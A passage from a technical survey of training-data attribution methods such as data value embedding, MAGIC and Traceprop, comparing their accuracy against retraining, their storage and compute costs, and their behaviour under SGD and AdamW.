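| b at step 3 | +0.625 | +0.391 | −0.859 |

A positive score means that skipping the use would raise the test loss.

To answer question A for a window, with the effect measured at the end of training, we add the embeddings of the example's uses in the window and multiply the sum by q. The user can choose the window after training, since it only determines which embeddings to add. For a in the window [2, 4], the sum is the single embedding −0.375, which is correct. Wang and colleagues use the same sum when they remove an example from the whole run, which introduces the repeated-use error.

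As in the SGD-influence backward pass, the calculation starts at the end of training and can stop at the start of the window.

### Working backward from stored gradients

The transition matrices contain Hessians, which normally require the model and its parameters at every step. Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with outer products of gradients, which they call the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. For SGD with averaged gradients, it is

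H_t ≈ (1/|B_t|) × (sum over z in B_t of g(z; θ_t) g(z; θ_t)ᵀ)

The outer product g gᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of g times the j-th.

Let P_t be the product of the transition matrices for all steps after t, so that e_t(z) = (η_t/|B_t|) P_t g(z; θ_t). Going back one step multiplies this product by Z_t:

P_(t−1) = P_t Z_t = P_t − (sum over z in B_t of e_t(z) g(z; θ_t)ᵀ)

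The embeddings at step t are therefore all that the algorithm needs to update the product for step t − 1. In practice it keeps a running matrix M_t = I − P_t, which starts at zero because no steps follow the last one. It then goes through the steps from last to first:

1. For every z in B_t, set e_t(z) = (η_t/|B_t|) (g − M_t g), where g is the gradient of z at step t.
2. Add e_t(z) gᵀ to the running matrix for every z in B_t, which gives M_(t−1).

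The backward pass uses only the gradients, learning rates and batch sizes recorded during training, so it can run without the model or the training data.

### How later examples wear down an earlier one

Writing out the running matrix shows where the effect of an early example goes. If g* is the gradient of z* at step s, then

e_s(z*) = (η_s/|B_s|) × (g* − sum over later uses of (g(z; θ_t) · g*) e_t(z))

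Each later use subtracts its own embedding, in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose that every batch holds one example, the learning rate is 0.1, and the last two examples have the same gradient g, of length 1. The last example's embedding is 0.1g, and the previous one's is 0.1 × (g − 0.1g) = 0.09g. Each additional later example with this gradient removes 10% of what remains, so 20 of them leave about 12% of the original 0.1g. A later example whose gradient is at right angles to g removes nothing.

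Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a passage on quantum computing that appears early in training. The passage matters less if later batches contain many similar ones, because those could teach the model the same things.

But an example with the opposite gradient removes just as much, because reversing g(z; θ_t) reverses both the dot product and the embedding, which leaves their product unchanged. In the one-parameter run, b moves θ in the opposite direction from a and still halves the effect of a. So a fading effect doesn't always mean that later data taught the same thing.

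### When gradients misjudge curvature

For a single example, the outer product can be far from the Hessian. For instance, a model with one parameter θ might give the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With cross-entropy loss, −log p, the squared gradient is (1 − p)² and the Hessian is p(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct label | Squared gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
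| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

These errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. When the model gives a label a probability of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten, the average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The errors don't cancel if the model is right more often than its probabilities imply, as can happen on training data after several epochs. The squared gradients are then too small, so the estimated effects fade too slowly.

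### Capturing and compressing the gradients

Storing a gradient for each use of an example would take even more space than storing a copy of the model at every step, because each batch contains several examples. Computing these gradients separately would also slow training, which normally uses only their average.

For a linear layer, however, the gradient of one example is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's inputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Training already computes both, so software attached to the layer can save them during the ordinary backward pass. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two vectors have 2,000 entries in total, while the gradient has a million.

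This advantage shrinks for text because every position in a passage has its own pair of vectors, and the gradient is the sum of the pairs' outer products. With 1,024 positions, the pairs for this layer would have about two million entries, twice as many as the gradient.

For large models, Wang and colleagues therefore shorten the vectors by multiplying them by fixed random matrices, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Shortening each vector to 32 entries, for example, reduces the gradient to 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per layer, the size they used for language models. They apply the same projection to the query gradient.

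The method also treats each layer separately, which ignores interactions between layers. The running matrix then becomes one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix per layer, instead of a single matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

Compression could make effects appear to fade faster than they do. In the full model, an example's gradient may be orthogonal to all later gradients, in which case its effect lasts. A compressed layer has only 1,024 mutually orthogonal directions, so some of the hundreds of thousands of later gradients will overlap with the example's gradient by chance. An overlap of either sign removes some of the effect, so these errors add up instead of cancelling.

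Wang and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for the compressed version. On GPT-2, they compared scores from projections to 256, 1,024 and 2,304 numbers per layer with scores from a projection to 4,096. The rankings agreed more closely than those of an influence function under the same compression. But the reference scores were also compressed, and a ranking can stay stable even if all early effects are underestimated.

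### Embeddings for intermediate checkpoints

The embeddings so far refer only to the final model. An extension called influence checkpointing also gives them for earlier models. It divides the run at K evenly spaced steps and makes a separate backward pass through each segment, from its end to its start. Each pass produces two things:

- the embedding of every use in the segment, for the model at the end of that segment
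- the product of the segment's transition matrices, which carries any earlier change across the whole segment

Multiplying an embedding by the product for each following segment, in order, gives the embedding at any later checkpoint. In the one-parameter run with checkpoints at steps 2 and 4, the pass through the first segment gives an embedding of −0.5 for the use of example a at step 0. The product for the second segment is 0.25, so the embedding for the final model is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125.

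The published pseudocode multiplies by these products on the wrong side, which applies the steps within a segment in reverse order. This changes the result whenever the matrices do not commute, but swapping the factors fixes the error. The claimed K-fold speedup is in elapsed time, since the passes can run in parallel, but total computation increases because the algorithm must build and apply the extra products.

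These embeddings are the entries I(s, t) of the table that answers all three questions, for every t with a checkpoint:

- **Question A** can use any checkpoint after the window as its measurement step.
- **Question B** needs checkpoints at both ends of the window. For each end, we add up the embeddings of all the example's earlier uses and multiply by that checkpoint's query vector, then subtract the start from the end.
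- **Question C** needs only the captured gradients, batch sizes and learning rates from the window.

Wang and colleagues showed how scores can change between checkpoints by training GPT-2 for three epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their query was a copy of a training passage about a military video game. That passage had the highest score after the second and third epochs, but after the first, a passage about the history of war scored higher. Their explanation is that the first epoch used the video game passage at a stage of training whose effects later steps had largely erased. They showed this for only one passage and had no retraining result to confirm the explanation.

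### Tests against retraining

To check the accuracy of their estimates, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on a tenth of the MNIST digits, using plain SGD. They retrained it without each of 100 randomly chosen examples in turn, first leaving the example out of only the last epoch and then out of every epoch. Removing an example from only the last epoch directly tests question A for a window, and DIT lacks this kind of test.

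In both cases, after 3 epochs and after 10, the embeddings ranked the examples much as retraining did, while the influence function's ranking was almost unrelated to retraining's. For a small convolutional network trained for 10 epochs, the embeddings' rank correlation with retraining was 0.82 for the last epoch and 0.68 for all epochs.

The repeated-use error may explain part of this drop. But early uses are also followed by many more steps, so the linear approximation's errors can build up more, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. It also tested only the easiest window, the last epoch, where few steps follow each use. It didn't test compression, because it used full gradients for these small networks.

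Another group, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), tested a larger network in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 20 epochs on the CIFAR-100 photographs. For each method, they compared the estimates for the 30 highest-scoring examples with the results of leave-one-out retraining. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Method | Trained with SGD | Trained with Adam |
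|---|---|---|
| Diff-In, their own method | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| SGD-influence | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Data value embedding | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Influence function | 0.33 | 0.36 |

If these figures are right, the shortcuts in data value embedding lower the correlation by only about 0.04 or 0.05. But Tan and colleagues write that SGD-influence was too slow for them to run, even though they list results for it. Each method also had its own set of 30 examples, so the correlations aren't strictly comparable. Tan and colleagues removed examples from the whole run, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for a window.

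Data value embedding had mixed results on practical tasks. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of them mislabelled, and measured how often each method ranked a mislabelled photograph above a correctly labelled one. Data value embedding did so 67% of the time, an influence function 65%, and a method based on nearest neighbours 76%. Data value embedding was better at choosing useful data. A network trained on the 20% of photographs it scored highest classified 39% of test images correctly, compared with 35% for a network trained on a random 20%.

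### Speed and storage on a language model

Wang and colleagues compared the speed of data value embedding with that of LoGRA, a fast implementation of the influence function that also compresses gradients. They used Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text dataset. Both methods ran on one A100 GPU.

| | LoGRA | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
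| Disk space | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Peak GPU memory while computing gradients | 63.6 GB | 64.6 GB |
| Peak GPU memory while computing embeddings | no such step | 0.84 GB |
| Training examples prepared per second | 42 | 668 |
| Training examples scored per second for a query | 640 | 640 |

Without compression, one gradient of this model would take up about 1.6 GB, so 171 GB would hold only about a hundred of them.

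The sixteenfold difference in speed arises because the methods compute gradients at different times. LoGRA recomputes them for every training example at the final model, which takes about as much work as another epoch. Data value embedding captures them during training, and the figure of 668 covers only the backward pass over the stored vectors. A full comparison would include any slowdown in training from capturing the gradients. Wang and colleagues expect none if the software writes to disk in the background, but they report no measurement.

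Data value embedding also needs more disk space with every epoch, because it stores a new vector each time training uses an example. LoGRA stores one vector per example, however many times training uses it.

If nobody captured the gradients during training, a fallback version can use saved checkpoints. It computes each example's gradient at the next checkpoint and treats the interval between two checkpoints as a single step. This loses the order within each interval, and computing the gradients removes most of the speed advantage. When Tan and colleagues scored 12 million image-caption pairs, data value embedding took 16.1 hours, TracIn took 15.9, and an influence function with EK-FAC took 4.1. These times suggest that they recomputed the gradients at several checkpoints.

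### Three phases of influence in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to find which stages of the Pythia-410M run mattered most. For each batch, they averaged the estimated effects of its examples on the final model's validation loss and divided the result by the learning rate at that step. The scores were very high in a brief opening phase, when the loss was falling quickly. They then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually until the end of training.

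The proposed explanation is based on gradient size. Gradients are large at the start and soon shrink, so the first examples make big changes that later, smaller gradients can't fully undo. After this opening phase, gradients stay at a similar size, and examples in the middle of the run keep less of their effect than examples near the end because more training steps follow them.

GPT-2 showed the same three phases when trained from scratch on the Pile or WikiText-103. When training continued from a pre-trained GPT-2, the final rise was missing on the Pile but present on WikiText-103. Wang and colleagues think three epochs on this smaller dataset led to overfitting.

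Because the scores are divided by the learning rate, their phases don't directly show how the effect of skipping a use changes during training. That effect is proportional to the actual learning rate, which in these runs rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero, it was only 2.4% of its peak when 90% of the decay was over, so the actual effect of late examples could fall while their scores rise. The scores also overstate the effect of examples used in the first few steps, when the learning rate was still close to zero.

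The formulas also assume SGD, while these models were trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Large early gradients therefore don't produce equally large updates, and the high scores in the opening phase may partly result from using formulas for the wrong optimizer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use SGD as a stand-in for AdamW and consider it effective in practice, but they didn't check any language model scores against retraining. Deng and colleagues later derived a version for AdamW.

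Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how far each example's update moved Pythia-1.4B towards its final parameters. The average was highest in the middle of training, at around step 40,000 of 143,000. This measure includes the learning rate and doesn't follow an update through later steps, so its peak can differ from the three phases without either result being wrong.

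### Selecting data only early and late

A data-selection experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the embeddings. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M by drawing twice as many candidates as each batch needed and keeping the half whose gradients were closest in direction to the gradient on a validation batch. Every run went through the whole dataset, so selection changed only the order of the examples.

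Selecting examples in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, while selecting only in the opening phase gave about half. Since these runs used the real optimizer and learning rates, they support the claim that the start of training matters, even if the SGD formula exaggerates how much.

The result for the middle of training is harder to interpret, because selection there added little on top of early and late selection but might have helped more on its own. A run that selected only in the middle, for the same number of steps, would show whether the timing or the total amount of selection matters.

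It is also unclear how much computation this saved. Wang and colleagues report that selecting data only early and late in training cut the extra computation more than fivefold, which is possible only if the run had fewer than 22,500 steps. But they also say the opening phase was less than 4% of training. If that phase is the first 2,000 steps, the run had more than 50,000 steps, and selecting early and late would have covered at least 64% of them.

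### Traceprop: measuring the cost of capture

*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) reports how much capturing gradients slows training in a similar design. Traceprop is software for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to a model while the original parameters stay fixed. Like data value embedding, it saves and compresses two vectors per layer during the ordinary backward pass. It also uses these vectors to build an approximation of the curvature similar to EK-FAC. Attribution tools usually need one or two extra passes through the training data to collect this information.

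On Pythia-1B, Traceprop lengthened training by 2.6%, with 0.9 percentage points from capturing gradients and 1.7 from the curvature. LogIX, the software for LoGRA, added 10.7% when it ran during training in its fastest configuration. On Pythia-6.9B, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. Nautival could not explain why Traceprop's overhead grew with the larger model. The Pythia-1B runs lasted only 200 steps, and both tools tracked only the small LoRA matrices, so the slowdown could differ when capturing gradients from every layer during pretraining.

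In a test of attribution quality on a small transformer, Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the curvature, Traceprop's score was between 0.59 and 0.60. However, these scores came from gradients computed on the finished model, so they don't test the gradients that Traceprop captures during training.

One run on GPT-2 compared the two kinds of gradient, using the same estimator for both. The LDS was 0.17 for captured gradients and 0.10 for gradients at the finished model, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07. Nautival concludes only that the captured gradients were no worse in that run.

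Two other experiments found no benefit from Traceprop. When Pythia-160M learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method's LDS rose above about 0.07, which is too low to distinguish the methods. In a search for mislabelled examples, self-influence gave exactly the same ranking as gradient length, which can be computed without an attribution method.

To answer questions about a window, the store must also keep the time of each use. Nautival describes the captured record as a sum over training, as in TracIn, and mentions no step numbers. The queries shown on the library's Python Package Index page, *Traceprop*, return an example's number, source and influence score, but not the training step.

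If the store adds up an example's gradients from several epochs, no later calculation can separate them. In a one-epoch run, each example has a single gradient, and a separate record of the batches would show when training used it. If the store kept each gradient separately, along with its step number and learning rate, it would contain what the backward recursion needs to compute data value embeddings. Traceprop's curvature matrices can't replace that recursion because they combine all the steps of the run without recording their order.

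## MAGIC: recomputing the run instead of storing it

Data value embedding saves space by compressing gradients, which makes its scores less exact. A user who can rerun training exactly can instead store a few checkpoints and recompute everything between them. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this approach to differentiate the whole training run with respect to each example's weight. The result is exact, but each query takes several times as much computation as training the model.

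### A weight for every example

Let a weight w_z multiply the loss on example z whenever training uses it. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting w_z to 0 gives the leave-one-out run. If everything else stays fixed, the final model's behaviour, such as its loss on a test example, is a function f of the weights. MAGIC computes the slope of f with respect to each weight at 1, then extends that slope in a straight line to predict a removal:

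change in f from removing z ≈ −∂f/∂w_z

To predict the effect of removing a group, it adds up the predictions for the group's members.

Ilyas and Engstrom call this slope the exact influence function. Unlike Koh and Liang's version, it follows the whole run.

For plain SGD, the slope is SGD-influence with the sign reversed. MAGIC extends the calculation to other optimizers and avoids storing the parameters at every step.

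### Differentiating the run step by step

Let s_t be the complete training state before step t. It contains the parameters and anything else the optimizer keeps, such as AdamW's running averages of the gradients and their squares. Let h_t be the update that turns s_t into s_(t+1). After training, MAGIC works as follows:

1. Set u to the gradient of f with respect to the final state s_T.
2. Go through the steps from T − 1 down to 0. At each step t:
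   - Recover the state s_t and the batch B_t.
   - For every z in B_t, differentiate u · h_t with respect to w_z. Call the result β_t(z) and add it to that example's total.
   - Replace u by the derivative of u · h_t with respect to s_t.
3. After step 0, return each example's total, which is ∂f/∂w_z.

With plain SGD, β_t(z) is −(η_t/|B_t|) u · g(z; θ_t), and each backward step replaces u with u − η_t H_t u, as in Hara and colleagues' method. With AdamW, the software differentiates the full update, so the scores also include the example's effect on the running averages, which change the size of later steps.

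Recovering s_t is the difficult part because training produces the states in forward order, but the calculation needs them in reverse. Standard differentiation software would save the intermediate results of every operation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would take terabytes even for a small model trained on handwritten digits. Saving only the state at each step takes less space but still requires one full copy per step.

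### How REPLAY rebuilds the states

MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which Engstrom and colleagues designed to save a few states and recompute the rest:

1. Divide the run into k equal segments and save the state at the start of each.
2. Rerun the last segment from its saved state, dividing it into k smaller segments and saving the state at the start of each.
3. Continue dividing the last segment until it contains only k steps, with all their states saved.
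4. Work backward through these steps, delete their states, and do the same for the segment before.

The division has about log_k T levels. Each level holds at most k states at a time, so storage is of order k log_k T. Each level repeats the run about once over the whole calculation, so the time is of order T log_k T training steps. A run of 10,000 steps with k = 10 has four levels and at most 40 saved states.

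Quirke and colleagues added to their Bergson library an alternative that takes less time but more space, with computation of order T and disk space of order √T. Saving a checkpoint every √T steps and rebuilding one segment at a time would achieve this, because each step is rerun only once. The Dynamic Influence Tracker's checkpoint algorithm also rebuilds parameters from a single level of checkpoints, but only for SGD.

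### Giving each use its own weight

MAGIC adds up β_t(z) over the run, which discards the timing. If each use of an example has its own weight, β_t(z) is the slope with respect to the weight at step t. The calculation stays the same, and the user only has to save the terms before adding them. To answer question A for a window [t1, t2], measured at the end of training, we add the terms inside the window and reverse the sign:

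A ≈ −(sum of β_t(z) for t from t1 to t2 − 1)

For the final parameter in the one-parameter run, the slopes for example a are 0.125 at step 0 and 0.375 at step 2. The window [2, 4] contains only the use of a at step 2, so the answer is −0.375, which is correct.

A run of 10,000 steps with 256 examples per batch has 2.56 million of these terms, which take up only about 10 MB per query at four bytes each. One backward pass is therefore enough to answer question A for every window, including windows the user chooses later. Changing the measurement step requires another pass. Answering question B requires a separate pass from t2 back to step 0, as in the Dynamic Influence Tracker.

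Ilyas and Engstrom did not test windows, but Engstrom and colleagues had already used example weights at a single step to select training data for an image-and-text model. They gave every candidate example a weight at step 2,800 of a 3,125-step run, whether or not it was in that step's batch. The slopes estimate the effect of adding a little of each example at that step. They used them to choose which examples to add or drop for the whole run, then repeated the process several times. On a standard benchmark, this beat the previous best method by about as much as that method beat random selection. Slopes from one late step were therefore useful for selecting data, though this doesn't show that they predict an example's effect at other steps.

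### Why the rerun has to match the original

To recover a state, the rerun must repeat the original training exactly. The user has to fix the order of the batches, any random changes to the data and any randomness inside the model. Checkpoints must include the optimizer's state as well as the parameters. Even then, a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. If the rerun drifts, MAGIC combines slopes from slightly different runs. The user can detect drift by comparing the state at the end of each rerun segment with the next saved checkpoint.

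Fixing the randomness also limits the result to one particular run, a setting Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. To learn how the data affect models in general, they suggest averaging over several seeds, which requires a separate run and differentiation for each.

A deterministic run can still give infinite or unhelpful slopes, and Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training setups often did. MAGIC needs a smooth setup, in which a small change to the weights changes the slopes only slightly. With wider layers, scaled-down final outputs and a normalisation step moved ahead of the activation functions, the image classifier ResNet-9 trained more smoothly and lost little accuracy. For Adam, adding a small positive number under a square root in the update helps to keep the slopes finite. These choices have to be made before training, so MAGIC won't work on every existing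 model, even with a full set of checkpoints.

Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest working around this by training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the initial model. But MAGIC then can't attribute anything to those first steps, and Wang and colleagues found their highest influence scores in the opening phase of training.

### Why an exact slope can mispredict a removal

Like SGD-influence, the slope measures the effect of a tiny change in a weight, so it can be wrong about full removal if f curves between 1 and 0. In the one-parameter run, the slope predicts that removing both uses of a will lower the loss on a test example at x = 0 by 0.31, but the loss actually falls by 0.20.

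Errors can be much larger for a group of similar examples. In the earlier run with three copies of a in a row, removing all three changes the final parameter by −1.75, but the prediction from the slopes is −0.75 because each slope is calculated with the other two copies still in the run.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) argues that more computation can't fix this error, because it comes from assuming that the effects of removing individual examples add up. The paper also notes that tests that remove examples at random may miss the error, although people often want to remove closely related examples, such as all the work of one artist.

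Gunn's alternative includes the curvature of f. It runs training forward along random directions in the space of weights and calculates derivatives of several orders at once. The stored results can then be used to predict how removing any small set of examples would affect any query, without another run. To reach an error of ε, both the extra computation and the storage grow roughly as 1/ε², so an error of 0.1 would require the space of about 100 models, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a separate weight for each use of an example, the same construction could in principle estimate influence during chosen windows too. But the guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and Gunn checked this only in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model.

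### Accuracy on groups of examples

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of examples, retraining with the same seed and batches, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of the data, the average rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned by training small added matrices. The best existing methods they tested reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, while the other methods' predictions needed rescaling. Its accuracy fell as they increased the share of data removed, up to 20%.

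The Bergson results from June 2026 confirm this for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. The rank correlation of 0.98 has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.005, and the linear correlation is also 0.98. The settings Quirke and colleagues give imply that the run had 288 steps, while Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run had 600. Both are much shorter than most pretraining runs.

A later test compared fine-tuning with training from scratch. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, obtained these rank correlations for MAGIC:

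| Training run | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Small language model fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The straight-line prediction was more accurate for the fine-tuned model, perhaps because fine-tuning on 2,048 examples changes a pretrained model only slightly. The near-perfect scores for fine-tuned language models may therefore not carry over to pretraining.

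MAGIC and SGD-influence calculate the same slope for plain SGD, so the formula can't explain why Hara and colleagues' average rank correlations for small networks were lower, at 0.45 to 0.75. The difference more likely comes from MAGIC's smoother training setups and from testing it on predicting the effects of random groups instead of ranking single examples.

Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a much larger, seven-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it for about 1,000 steps, again through small added matrices, and scored each token (a word or part of a word) by its effect on the loss for a set of biosecurity questions. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC can find influential data at this scale, but the test did not measure how accurately it ranks the remaining tokens.

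None of these tests removed examples from only part of a run. Removing an example from one window changes fewer weights than removing it throughout, so the straight-line prediction might be at least as good, but this needs its own retraining test.

### The problem of many queries

For a single test image on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about three to five times as long as training the model. The two methods Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with were 20 to 100 times slower, because they had to process the whole training set first. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs barely increases, so MAGIC loses its advantage after tens of queries.

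If only the average effect over many queries matters, one pass is enough. Differentiation is linear, so starting the pass with the average of the query vectors gives the average of the scores.

Chen and colleagues used this property to estimate separate scores for 500 queries from only 50 or 100 backward passes. Each pass starts with a different weighted combination of the query vectors. Their method then reconstructs each query's scores as closely as the measured combinations allow. This requires one extra forward calculation per pass. SPELL, the version that best predicted the results of retraining, gave the following rank correlations when they removed 1% of the data.

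| Training run | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Short stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes, SPELL achieves less than 40% of MAGIC's correlation. It still beats using the 50 passes on 50 of the queries, which gave an average correlation of 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues did not compare SPELL with SOURCE or the influence function, which may offer similar accuracy with less computation.

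### Choosing which robot demonstrations to collect

MAGIC suits robot training because one query can cover the whole goal. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which demonstrations people should record for a robot that learns by imitation. A vision-language model proposes practice tasks, and people record a few demonstrations of each. MAGIC then scores each demonstration by its effect on the loss over a small set of demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. People record the next batch for the task with the highest average score. *GUILD* recomputes the scores after every batch because a task may become less valuable once the dataset has enough demonstrations of it.

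In real-robot tests, success rates averaged about 25% better than when Dass and colleagues collected data equally from all the tasks the vision-language model had proposed. In simulation, this approach also did better than the average of eight roboticists who planned their own data collection. The gain over equal collection suggests that MAGIC's scores helped, although the main comparisons didn't include an attribution method that needs less compute. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that smaller batches give more accurate scores but require more frequent recomputation.

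### Storage against recomputation for one run

Suppose we train a model with one billion parameters for 10,000 steps, using AdamW and 32-bit numbers. The parameters take 4 GB and each of AdamW's two running averages takes another 4 GB, so one complete state is 12 GB. The table compares several ways to make every state available in reverse order, assuming the original run saves the first level of checkpoints.

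| What to save | Checkpoints | Working space | Extra forward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 120 TB | almost none | none |
| Every second step | 60 TB | almost none | half a run |
| Every 100 steps | 1.2 TB | 1.2 TB | about one run |
| REPLAY with k = 10 | 0.12 TB | 0.36 TB | about three runs |

If MAGIC saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, it needs working space for the 100 states of the segment it is processing, and it can reuse that space for every segment. Recomputing the states takes one extra run of forward training but reduces storage by a factor of 50 compared with saving every step.

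The last column covers only rebuilding the states, but MAGIC must also differentiate through each step. Several queries can share the rebuilt states, but MAGIC must differentiate separately for each query and keep a separate vector u, which takes another 12 GB.

If we know the window in advance, we can save fewer checkpoints. For the window [4,000, 5,000], with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the requirements are:

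| Question | Steps to go back through | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A, measured at step 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 TB |
| A, measured at the end of training | 6,000 | 0.72 TB |
| B | 5,000 | 0.6 TB |

Each case also needs the 1.2 TB of working space. Question C needs only the checkpoint at step 4,000 and a forward rerun of the window.

### Comparison with stored gradient sketches

The main alternative is to store a compressed gradient, or sketch, for each use of an example, as data value embedding does. The space needed depends on the number of uses rather than the size of the full training state. For a model with 100 linear layers, a sketch that keeps 1,024 four-byte numbers per layer takes up about 0.41 MB.

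| Examples per batch | Uses in 10,000 steps | Sketches | Checkpoints and working space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 320,000 | 0.13 TB | 2.4 TB |
| 256 | 2.56 million | 1.05 TB | 2.4 TB |
| 2,048 | 20.5 million | 8.4 TB | 2.4 TB |

Sketches take less space for batches of up to about 590 examples. *LoRIF* describes storing each layer's 32 × 32 sketch as the product of two 32-entry vectors. This would reduce the space by a factor of 16, but its experiments used only gradients from the finished model.

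Sketches are much faster when there are many queries. In the *LoRIF* experiments, scoring 1,000 queries for a seven-billion-parameter model took 36 seconds with 81 GiB of stored gradients, or about eight minutes with 647 GiB and better results. MAGIC needs three to five training runs per query, so 1,000 queries would take 3,000 to 5,000 runs. But sketches are less accurate. In the main GPT-2 comparison in *LoRIF*, stored gradients reached a rank correlation with retraining of at most 0.34, compared with 0.98 for MAGIC in the Bergson test, although the setups differ.

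### Which method to use

Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full differentiation that time and computing power allow. They recommend MAGIC when accuracy is crucial or the exact order of the influential examples matters, and a reusable store of gradients when there are many queries. If only a model's final checkpoint is public, users can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning. Training a small adapter instead of the full model takes less computing.

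This advice needs two changes for questions about a training window. The suggested gradient stores come from a single checkpoint, so they can't separate early uses of an example from late ones, and the user needs one sketch per use instead. Bergson doesn't include data value embedding, but the dattri library does.

A known window may also be short enough to make retraining worth considering. We can rerun the window from the checkpoint at t1 without an example and get the exact answer for every query. This takes one rerun per example, while the computation for MAGIC depends on the number of queries. The approximate computation for question A in the window [4,000, 5,000], measured at step 5,000, is as follows, assuming that MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training over the same steps.

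| Task | Retraining the window | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, 100 queries | 1 full run | 30 to 50 full runs |
| 50,000 examples, 1 query | 5,000 full runs | 0.3 to 0.5 of a run |
| 50,000 examples, 1,000 queries | 5,000 full runs | 300 to 500 full runs |

Retraining is best for the first task and MAGIC for the second. For the third, sketches are the only practical one of the three methods unless the queries can share a single average.

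If neither the windows nor the queries are known before training, saving checkpoints with the optimizer's state leaves the most options open. The user can later use the same 1.2 TB of checkpoints to retrain a window without a few suspect examples, run MAGIC for an important query, or rerun part of training to capture sketches. Sketches alone can't be used for retraining or MAGIC, because they don't contain enough information to rebuild the model.

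## How far the estimates can be trusted: an audit with AdamW

Most of the methods so far follow the updates of plain SGD, but developers now train most large models with AdamW. In May 2026, Deng and colleagues measured how much error this mismatch causes and how much remains after correcting for it. They started from the data value embedding version of SGD-influence and compared its estimates with TSLOO, the true effect of skipping one use of an example.

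They sort the errors into three kinds:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula differs from the actual training procedure. Recorded batches and learning rates prevent some of them, which leaves the optimizer as the main problem.
- Algorithm errors come from shortcuts in the calculation, chiefly the linear approximation.
- System errors come from hardware effects such as rounding. They affect retraining too, so no attribution method can remove them.

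### Why the SGD recursion fails for AdamW

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter. If G_t is the average gradient of the batch at step t, they are

m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) G_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) G_t²

Both start at zero, so AdamW divides them by 1 − β₁^(t+1) and 1 − β₂^(t+1) to correct for their low early values. With m̂_t and v̂_t for the corrected averages, the update is

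θ_(t+1) = (1 − η_t λ) θ_t − η_t m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The first average, the momentum, spreads an example's push over many steps. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the gradient has a weight of 0.1 at its own step, 0.09 at the next, and so on. If the scaling stays constant, 10% of the push arrives immediately, 65% within ten steps and 90% within 22. This makes the answer to question C less precise, because when an example is used near the end of a window, most of its direct push comes after the window closes.

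Dividing by √v̂_t causes a different problem, because the update is no longer proportional to the gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter and the first batch holds two examples, with gradients 3 and 1. The second batch has an average gradient of 2. We set β₂ to 0.95, as in the MNIST runs below, and ignore weight decay and ε.

| | Real run | Without the first example |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient at step 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
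| Change in θ at step 0 | −η | −η |
| Average gradient at step 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in θ at step 1 | −η | −0.875η |

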